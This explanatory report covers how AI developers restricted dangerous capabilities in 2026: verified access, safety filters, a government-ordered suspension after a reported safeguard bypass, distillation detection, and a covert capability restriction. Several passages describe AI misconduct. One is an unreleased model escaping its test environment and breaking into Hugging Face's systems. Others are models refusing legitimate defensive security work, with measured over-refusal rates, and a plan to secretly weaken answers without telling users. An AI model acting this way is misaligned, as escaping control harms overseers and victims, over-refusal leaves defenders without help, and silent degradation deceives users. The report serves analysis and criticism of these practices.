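Anthropic's results suggest how large the loss could be. The company asked Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer restrictions, to design proteins that attach to particular targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Two outside organizations tested the designs for 12 targets and found that nearly half worked, compared with the 10 to 15 percent that Anthropic calls typical. A laboratory that needed ten working designs would have to test about 20 at the higher rate and between 67 and 100 at the typical one. The loss from falling back to Opus 5 is probably smaller than this, because the typical rate is not Opus 5's rate.

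Verifying users did not immediately end the restrictions. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan for academic and nonprofit laboratories that required the company to verify the head of each laboratory. Biologists and chemists who joined were still limited to Opus models for their research.

### Verified access for biologists

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets vetted professionals use its models with filters designed for research and development, while all other safeguards stay in place. The company developed the part of the program that covers Mythos models with the US government and enrolled the first participants by late August. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. By November, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply for its advanced biology capabilities through the program.

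The program combines restricted access with a more permissive filter, and the threshold rule shows why that can work. Suppose a question about a virus has a 1 in 5 million chance of leading to harm when an anonymous user asks it. With *v* at $5 and *H* at $50 million, the threshold is 1 in 10 million, so the developer should block the question. If verifying users makes misuse a hundred times less likely, the chance falls to 1 in 500 million and the developer should answer.

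The answer may also be worth far more to a professional. If it is worth $500, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100,000. In this example, either change alone would justify an answer. A rule that treats everyone alike has to use average values of *p* and *v*, which makes it too strict for most scientists and possibly too lenient for some anonymous users.

A mistake in verification could be more serious than an ordinary false negative. A dishonest scientist may have the skill and equipment to do more damage than an amateur, and someone who steals a verified account gets past the stricter filter until the theft is noticed. In the example, if the possible harm from a verified user were ten times larger, the threshold for a $5 answer would fall to 1 in 100 million. The developer should still answer, but with less room for error. In 2025, Anthropic said it monitored customers who had exemptions,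 watched for leaks of their account access keys, and required them to meet security standards.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. It acknowledged in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. It limits the program to selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*, applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and describe research that fits their institution's mission.

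These requirements favor established institutions. A large drug company can easily show that virus research fits its mission, while a scientist between jobs or at a new start-up may find this difficult even if the work is just as legitimate. Developers could reduce the problem by letting outside bodies, such as professional associations or national biosafety agencies, vouch for individual scientists, but developers would then have to trust those bodies' checks.

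## Hacking ability: restricted release, filters and a full suspension

Verified access matters even more in cybersecurity than in biology, because attackers and defenders often ask identical questions. An engineer trying to repair a bank's software and a criminal trying to break into it both need to find its flaws. Anthropic's Mythos-class models are unusually good at finding such flaws, and between April and July 2026 they were subject to restricted access, filters and a full suspension.

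| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | About 150 selected organizations | Restricted access |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | Everyone | Filters with a fallback |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | The selected organizations | Restricted access, without the security filters |
| June 12 | Both | Nobody | Suspension |
| June 26 | Mythos 5 | A set of US organizations | Restricted access |
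| July 1 | Fable 5 | Everyone | Filters with a fallback, including a new filter |

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it said it could not share the model with the public because hackers might use it to break into computer networks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). Instead, Anthropic gave access to companies that defend or supply important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. ITPro names Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco among the partners, and TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* puts the total at about 150 organizations.

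Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

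The main benefit of a restricted release is the head start it gives defenders. Suppose the partners' software contains 1,000 serious flaws that the model can find, and each week the partners fix 10 percent of those that remain. They fix 100 in the first week but only 39 in the tenth, after which about 350 are left. Each further week of delay adds less protection, while everyone outside the program still goes without the model. A head start is therefore a good reason for a temporary restriction but a weak one for a permanent restriction, unless new flaws appear as fast as the partners fix the old ones.

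The head start also ends when someone else releases an equally capable model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a public model, reached a similar level in the British institute's tests and became the second model to complete a simulated attack of this kind. The institute thinks such skills are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work. If so, other developers will reach the same level even without trying to build a hacking tool.

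### Fable 5's filters

By June, Anthropic considered its safeguards strong enough for a public release. It gave Fable 5 filters for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model, all with the same fallback to Opus 4.8. The Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the security filters.

The filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average covers all subjects and all users, so the rate could be much higher among people who work in security.

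Specialists complained immediately. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research for IBM's X-Force security team, as saying that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security researcher, found that just asking for secure code triggered the filters. Anthropic had expected some of this because it had set a wide safety margin.

In Anthropic's own tests, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to get around them. Outside researchers in a bounty program spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so and found no universal jailbreak. The British institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period.

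Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including that of business customers. The records help it find attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests. Anthropic says the policy has real drawbacks in its dealings with customers.

### The export-control order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

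The order was written as an access restriction, but American users lost Fable 5 even though the order did not apply to them. Foreign users with no interest in hacking also lost it, including British hospitals, companies and researchers, according to a member of Parliament quoted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

The government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department probably sent an "is informed" letter, which can impose a license requirement on one company without the usual public rulemaking. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners' remote use of American software, though in January the House of Representatives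 had passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials gave no details and demanded that the company withdraw the model within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

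In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". The government has not published that evaluation. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said this kind of letter did not require review by other departments.

### Counting harm relative to other models

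Anthropic argued that withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent almost no harm. Through the reported bypass, the model had identified some software flaws and demonstrated how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested could demonstrate the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

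This argument is sound in principle. Suppose an attack would do damage *H*, and succeeds with probability *p* using the withdrawn model and *r* using the best alternative. If the attacker switches, withdrawing the model prevents expected harm of (*p* − *r*)*H* instead of *pH*, and prevents none if the alternative is just as good. With *H* at $10 million, *p* at 30 percent and *r* at 10 percent, the benefit is $2 million instead of $3 million.

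But alternatives also reduce what honest users lose, as they do under a cap. During the suspension, for example, programmers could still use Opus 4.8. A fair comparison weighs the harm a model adds beyond the alternatives against the value it adds beyond them.

According to Nolan, an administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the capability level Mythos had reached. The official was judging harm by what the model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was judging it by what the bypass had already exposed. Anthropic's measure is right if the bypass unlocked only a few tasks, and the official's is right if it unlocked everything.

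Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. We Got This Covered reported that a White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Neither claim came with published evidence, and verifying that a bypass works does not establish how much it unlocks. Anthropic described the bypass as narrow and said that government researchers who tested the safeguards before and after the fix agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

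The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added a filter aimed at the reported technique, so the bypass was probably narrow. Officials would probably not have accepted such a specific fix if they still believed the whole defense had failed.

But officials had to decide before most of this testing was done. Suppose that each week of suspension costs users $20 million, after allowing for the other models they can use, and that a broad bypass would cause an extra $1 billion of damage a week. Suspending the model is then justified if the chance that the bypass is broad exceeds 2 percent. On the first day, officials could reasonably have thought the chance was that high. If a week of tests lowered it to 0.1 percent, another week of suspension would cost $20 million to prevent an expected $1 million of damage. Even on the government's assumptions, the case for suspension depended on how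 quickly officials could find out whether the bypass was broad.

The official's claim that Mythos was unique also looks doubtful. GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview in the British tests, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger. Yet according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could have tried GPT-5.5 instead, though its safeguards may have kept ordinary customers from using its full abilities.

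Counting harm this way can fail badly if every developer does it. Suppose ten companies offer models that could each help with the same attack. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, although withdrawing all ten would prevent the attack. Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to single out one company, but it doesn't show that the shared level of risk is acceptable. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, under a transparent legal process that applies to all leading developers.

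The best alternative to a restricted model also improves over time. In 2025, the AI Security Institute found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in hacking ability. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, but the institute did not predict whether open-weight models would match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they match them within months, restricting one model mostly delays access to that level of hacking ability.

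Anthropic has proposed a scheme for rating bypasses that would make such disputes clearer, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria: how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models; how many kinds of attack it helps with; how much work it takes to use; and how easily others can obtain it. Under this scheme, the two sides in June would have disagreed mainly about the second criterion, which testers can check.

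The order may also have made developers less willing to discuss the dangers of their models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a weapon. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could make companies less open with the government about their models. A company that expects its warnings to lead to a shutdown has a reason to withhold them, which would leave regulators with less information for their next decision.

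### The return on July 1

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. This limit matters because an attacker who keeps trying will probably get past a filter that fails 1 percent of the time. The 99 percent figure covers only the reported technique, not other ways past the safeguards.

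The new filter flagged harmless requests more often in routine coding and debugging, as Poireault (2026) also noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. By Anthropic's reasoning, this was a poor trade, because the filter inconvenienced programmers to block tasks that many other models would do. But the filter was much better than a continued suspension. If it wrongly sent an extra 1 percent of requests to Opus 4.8, it would take about 1,900 days to burden users as much as the 19-day suspension did, since users fell back on an older model in both cases.

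Until July 7, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly usage limits on Fable 5. After that, they had to buy usage credits. Anthropic gave no safety reason for the 50 percent limit. At the original launch, it had planned a similar staged release to subscribers, saying that demand would be high and hard to predict and that it would extend access when capacity allowed. The July limit was therefore probably also about capacity. It came with the new safety filter but would have done little for security, since subscribers could use their allowance for anything the filter let through.

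Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Under an executive order signed in June, developers may voluntarily share a model up to 30 days before release. Testing in that period could reveal a weakness before anyone depends on the model, so officials would be less likely to have to choose between keeping a doubtful safeguard and cutting off every user.

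### Do filters hinder defenders more than attackers?

Defenders have to study the tools that attackers use. They may need a model to explain a piece of malicious software, or to confirm that a flaw is real before they repair it. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse this kind of work. They used 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers.

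| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analyzing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |
| Containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Stating that the user had permission | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |

The models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones, as defensive requests often do, rather than simply reacting to forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which requests the models would refuse. Predictions based on the presence of suspicious words and statements of permission scored 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning scored 0.83.

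Statements of permission backfired, raising the refusal rate from 13.7 to 21.8 percent on otherwise identical requests. Because attackers also claim to have permission, a model may have learned to treat the claim as a warning sign.

The study has three limitations as evidence about Fable 5. It tested models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now far out of date. It counted vague answers as refusals. And it included no attackers, so it shows that defenders lose help, but not that they lose more than attackers do.

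More recent evidence comes from individual cases. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bianco (2026) recounts in *The safety penalty* that Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. Switching to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response. Bianco argues that most organizations could not have switched so quickly, while attackers can choose an unrestricted model from the start.

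*Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by the engineer techtipsy, describes a similar problem from November. Claude found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but safeguards stopped it partway through the fix. The engineer then turned to GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw and helped repair it.

Whether a filter hurts defenders more than attackers depends on how good the unrestricted models are. Suppose a filter blocks 95 percent of attackers' requests and 10 percent of defenders', that every blocked attacker switches to an open-weight model, and that blocked defenders do the work by hand. If the open-weight model is 90 percent as useful, attackers lose 9.5 percent of the stronger model's value. Defenders lose 10 percent, assuming they get no value from the model on blocked tasks. If the open-weight model is only half as useful, attackers lose 47.5 percent, far more than defenders.

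Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 and the engineers' criticism of its filters therefore rest on the same fact: blocking Fable 5 from doing a task adds little protection if weaker public models can already do it. The case for filters is strongest for abilities that no unrestricted model has.

### Verified access for security work

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by letting vetted users do more. A verified account solves the permission problem that Campbell and colleagues found, because the developer checks a user's claim once, outside the conversation, instead of asking the model to judge whether a stranger is telling the truth.

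Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program used to offer one level of access to some Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorized attacks to test an organization's security | Authorized tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
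| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

The checks become stricter as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. An individual applying for the Defense tier needs a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants its testers to mount practice attacks must also provide evidence such as professional certificates and past work, and confirm that it has background checks in place. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government.

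The numerical limits in the upper tiers cap the number of users in each organization. This makes sense because each additional user adds an account that an attacker could steal. If each account had a 0.1 percent chance of theft in a year, an organization with 25 users would have about a 2.5 percent chance of losing at least one, and an organization with 1,000 would have about a 63 percent chance. An organization that exceeds its limit in the developer console loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

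Verified users still face restrictions. All tiers prohibit extortion, attacks that overwhelm a service, and mass destruction of data or devices. Anthropic warns that the filters may still block some permitted work. Members generally have to let the company retain their data, although some organizations with an existing exemption do not.

The engineer who wrote the November post objected to the identity check, the loss of privacy and the wait. Anthropic says ordinary developers do not need the program to review code or patch known issues, but this engineer was blocked while fixing a simple flaw. Even a two-day wait can be too long during an attack, so a security team has to apply before it needs help. Small companies without security staff are the least likely to apply in advance.

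OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its most capable hacking models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, but the companies differed more in what they offered everyone else in the spring. At that time, OpenAI had a public model that did about as well in the British tests as the one Anthropic was withholding. OpenAI's policy gave ordinary defenders access sooner but shortened the head start of Glasswing's partners.

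### The stronger models of late 2026

Anthropic kept the same division when it released new versions on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the version for everyone, with strong security and biology filters, and Mythos as the version for approved users. Both cost $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and more than $20 for Mythos Preview. Lower prices and wider eligibility have made these abilities much easier to get than in April, so Anthropic now depends mostly on its filters and identity checks to prevent misuse.

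Before releasing Astra, one of its newest models, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.

The British institute then built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The institute's blog post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, gives a median cost of $168 and reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

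The test had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also notes that the researchers had disabled the models' security safeguards, so the results show what an attacker could gain by getting past the safeguards, not what a member of the public could do. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience immediately.

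Anthropic's argument from June would be much less convincing for a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. Weaker models could do everything the reported bypass had exposed in Fable 5, but GPT-5.6 Sol could not do what Astra did. On this test, *r* was close to zero and *p* close to one, so nearly all the harm from a successful attack would be additional until other models caught up.

The low cost also means that a usage cap would not replace filters. The lowest API tier that OpenAI listed for Astra in November allowed $500 of use a month. If customers paid about what the computing cost, that would cover almost three such attacks at $168 each, or ten at $50. A cap low enough to prevent even one would leave ordinary programmers with very little use of the model.

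### Keeping models inside the company

The strictest form of restricted access is to keep a model inside the company. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. Many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

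An internal-only rule would prevent outsiders from misusing a model through a public account, but not theft, misuse by employees, or harmful actions by the model itself. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, and OpenAI had removed its guardrails for the test. A limit on the number of users could not have stopped that incident, because it did not require a malicious user. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

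Keeping a model internal would also deprive defenders of the head start that Glasswing gave them. If a rival released a similar model six months later, companies would face new attacks without having used those months to repair their software. A developer could reduce this risk by using the model internally to search for flaws and sending the results to the companies that can fix them. Defenders would get much of the benefit without access to the model, but the developer would have to check and report each flaw and still contain the model while it searched.

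## Copying a model or building a rival: volume signals and topic filters

Companies can use an existing AI model to build a competing one, either by training their own model on its answers or by having it help write their training software. Anthropic tries to prevent both. It detects copying mainly through patterns across many requests and accounts, and it restricts engineering help with a topic filter. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to apply that restriction without telling users.

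### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, usually a weaker one, on a stronger model's answers. The developer writes many questions, collects the stronger model's answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models.

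A single answer is almost useless for copying a model, and the request for it can look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a typical prompt that any business might send, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. The harm comes from collecting thousands or millions of such answers.

Nobody has published a harm curve for distillation, but it is probably S-shaped. A few hundred answers would barely change a large model, millions might improve it a lot, and beyond some point more answers would add little. A developer that could keep each buyer below the steep part of the curve would prevent most of the harm without judging any single request. Volume limits therefore suit distillation much better than weapons questions, where one answer may be enough to cause harm.

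Anthropic's main safety argument is that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also worries that foreign governments could use copied models for surveillance and military purposes, and that copying undermines American controls on chip exports. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since distillation gives competitors abilities for a fraction of the cost of developing them independently.

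### The campaigns Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude, exchanging a total of more than 16 million messages and answers with it.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted to copy | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Request data that led to specific researchers |
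| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

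The number of exchanges is only a rough guide to the harm. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the total, but some of its requests were probably more useful than average. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards when training a model by trial and error.

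Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic had disclosed too little for its claims to be fully believable and had not explained why it couldn't stop the copying. He suspects that models tend to reveal their reasoning when prompted in certain ways, and that developers can't fully prevent this without making the models less capable. He would have little sympathy for Anthropic if the Chinese companies had simply paid for ordinary answers. Anthropic's report also doesn't estimate how much the copied answers improved anyone's model, the most important figure for judging the harm.

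### Finding a pattern across requests

A signal that is weak in a single request can become strong when a developer looks at many requests from the same account. Suppose 2 percent of ordinary requests ask for step-by-step reasoning, compared with 40 percent of a copier's requests, and one account in 1,000 belongs to a copier. If the developer flagged every request for step-by-step reasoning, about 98 percent of the flagged requests would come from honest customers. But over 100 requests, an honest account would ask for step-by-step reasoning about twice and a copier's account about 40 times, so a threshold of 20 would separate them almost perfectly.

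A copier can defeat this test by sending one request from each of 100 accounts. The developer then has to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. It also compared internet addresses. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The test can also flag honest companies. A software company may send thousands of nearly identical prompts a day because its app inserts each customer's data into a fixed template. Repetition alone would make that company look as if it were copying the model. Anthropic therefore looks for a combination of very high volume in a few subjects, repetitive structure, and content that is especially valuable for training.

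This kind of monitoring counts requests, as a quantity limit does, but it also depends on what they contain, as a filter does, so the developer needs stored text such as Anthropic's 30-day records.

After the February findings, Anthropic built classifiers to spot these patterns, shared technical details with other developers and cloud companies, and tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the kinds copiers used most. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. A copier caught by Fable 5's distillation filter can still train on the fallback model's answers but doesn't get Fable 5's best ones.

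### Why a cap per account becomes a price

Suppose a buyer wants *N* answers, each account can get at most *k*, and each account costs *a* to set up. The buyer needs *N*/*k* accounts and pays *aN*/*k*, ignoring rounding. The cap adds *a*/*k* to the price of each answer, but the buyer can still get all *N*.

The February figures show how small that addition can be. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. Someone who asks 22 questions a day reaches that number in a month, so a cap low enough to restrict these accounts would also have restricted many ordinary users. If each account cost $1 (an invented figure), all 24,000 would have cost $24,000, or 0.15 cents per answer.

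The answers themselves would cost much more than the accounts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an exchange with 1,000 tokens each way costs 4.8 cents, and 16 million exchanges cost $768,000. A cap of 67 answers per account would raise the cost of the accounts tenfold to $240,000, still less than a third of the token cost.

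The rule would stop an honest person with one account after 67 answers, but people willing to break it could get more for a modest fee.

Raising *a*, the cost of each account, is usually better than lowering *k*, the cap on answers per account. If every new customer had to complete an identity check that took $20 worth of effort, an honest customer would do this once, while a buyer with 24,000 accounts would need $480,000 worth of effort. Banning suspicious accounts also helps. If Anthropic banned each copying account after 100 answers on average, the buyer would need 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. The bans would have the same effect as a cap of 100 answers, but only on accounts that looked suspicious.

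### What a limit per customer would need

A limit per verified customer would prevent a buyer from getting a larger allowance by opening more accounts. To enforce this limit, a developer would have to know which organization controls each account, including through subsidiaries. It would also have to add up that organization's use across the developer's own service and the cloud platforms that sell the same model. Resellers would have to identify their customers, because the developer would otherwise see only the reseller.

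The limit would also have to be high, because large companies legitimately make millions of requests. With a limit of 1 million exchanges per customer, DeepSeek's whole campaign would have fitted into one customer's allowance, and MiniMax would have needed at least 14 customers. If MiniMax could set up each convincing shell company for $10,000, the extra cost would be one cent per answer, which is less than with $1 accounts capped at 67 exchanges each. Better identity checks therefore don't help much if the developer raises the limit in proportion.

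A developer could give new customers a low limit and raise it once they explain how they will use the answers. That would work better than a single high limit, although it would slow down honest companies that grow quickly. Someone copying a model could collect answers from several developers and stay below the limit at each, so the developers would have to compare what they see. Anthropic already shares signs of copying with other companies, but a common limit would also require the companies to share customers' usage totals.

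### Fable 5's hidden restriction

A rival can benefit from a model without copying its answers. For example, Fable 5 is very capable at programming, and a rival could use it to help build the software that trains a new model.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's original system card for Fable 5, which described a restriction on such requests that would be hidden from users. The restriction covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as the software for their initial training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic planned to change the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity, or add a small set of specially trained parameters.

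Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The effect on those organizations could still be large. If they sent as many requests as the average customer, at least 30 percent of their requests would get weaker answers. If they sent ten times as many, at least 3 percent would.

The launch announcement listed filters for cybersecurity, biology and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever a filter sent their request to another model. It didn't mention the hidden restriction, which appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card.

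Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting the topic. First, it was concerned that Claude could speed up other developers whose models posed similar risks but might have weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this danger was. Second, its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical restriction would also slow companies that ignored the ban.

Anthropic kept the restriction secret because people can test a visible filter repeatedly to find out what it blocks. A visible filter therefore has to be robust, and building a robust filter takes time. Anthropic thought a hidden restriction could be narrower, which would let it release Fable 5 sooner and with very few false positives.

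Anthropic reported that early prototypes of the restriction, which weakened the model on purpose, caused repeated failures of reasoning and signs of apparent distress. It found no increase in such signs in the version it launched.

Critics on social media objected to the policy within hours of the release on June 9, and on June 10 Anthropic announced that it would make the restriction visible. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes a spokesperson who apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as cybersecurity requests did, and software that called the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal. The spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the new filter.

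Some critics objected to the secrecy, some thought Anthropic should not restrict AI research at all, and some thought it was using safety as an excuse to hold back competitors. Making the restriction visible addressed only the complaint about secrecy.

### What secrecy costs users

When a visible filter makes a mistake, the user can rephrase the request, try another model or complain. A user whose answer is weakened without notice doesn't know to do any of these, and may spend days looking for a fault in their own work. They would presumably also pay Fable 5's full price for the weaker answer.

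The developer also loses information when it hides a restriction. If a visible filter wrongly flags 1,000 requests and 5 percent of those users complain, the developer gets 50 examples to correct the filter with. A hidden restriction produces no such complaints, so the developer has to find mistakes through its own tests, and nobody outside the company can check its claim that mistakes are rare. The company could also widen the restriction later without users noticing.

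An invented example shows why Anthropic might have thought secrecy was the better choice, though that reasoning is incomplete. Suppose 20,000 of a million requests concern machine learning. A hidden restriction wrongly weakens 100 of them, and each answer loses half its value, so the total loss equals 50 full answers. A visible filter has to be broader, so it wrongly flags 500 requests, but the fallback model preserves 80 percent of the value. The total loss is then 100 full answers, twice as much.

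But once people know that a hidden restriction exists, anyone who asks about machine learning has a reason to distrust the answer. If the effort of checking reduces the value of each answer by 2 percent, the loss across the 20,000 requests equals another 400 full answers. Secrecy is then much worse than the visible filter, and in this example it is worse whenever checking reduces an answer's value by more than 0.25 percent.

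Several critics described this loss of trust. Lambert wrote that he could no longer rely on the best available model for work in his own profession. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter that sent AI research requests to a weaker model. Anthropic did something close to this the next day. Lambert welcomed the change but thought it did not fully repair the damage.

The restriction would also have harmed outside research. Researchers who tested Fable 5's skill at AI engineering could not have told whether a poor result came from the model or from the restriction. AI safety researchers often train models themselves, so their requests can resemble a competitor's. Anthropic expected the vast majority of AI research to be unaffected, but individual researchers could not tell whether their own work was affected.

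A large rival would have been better able than these researchers to detect the restriction, because its engineers can compare Fable 5's work with that of other models and measure how well the resulting software performs. It might still have missed a subtle weakness, especially if it had never seen what Fable 5 could do without the restriction. But the restriction was probably hardest to detect for the people Anthropic had least reason to slow down.

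### Who may use the best model for AI research?

Even a visible restriction affects who can use the strongest model to build the next one. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic, the leading laboratory, had restricted the wrong party because it still allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research. In his view, this would let the frontier keep advancing while increasing the imbalance of power. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed instead that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, and that everyone else should have access.

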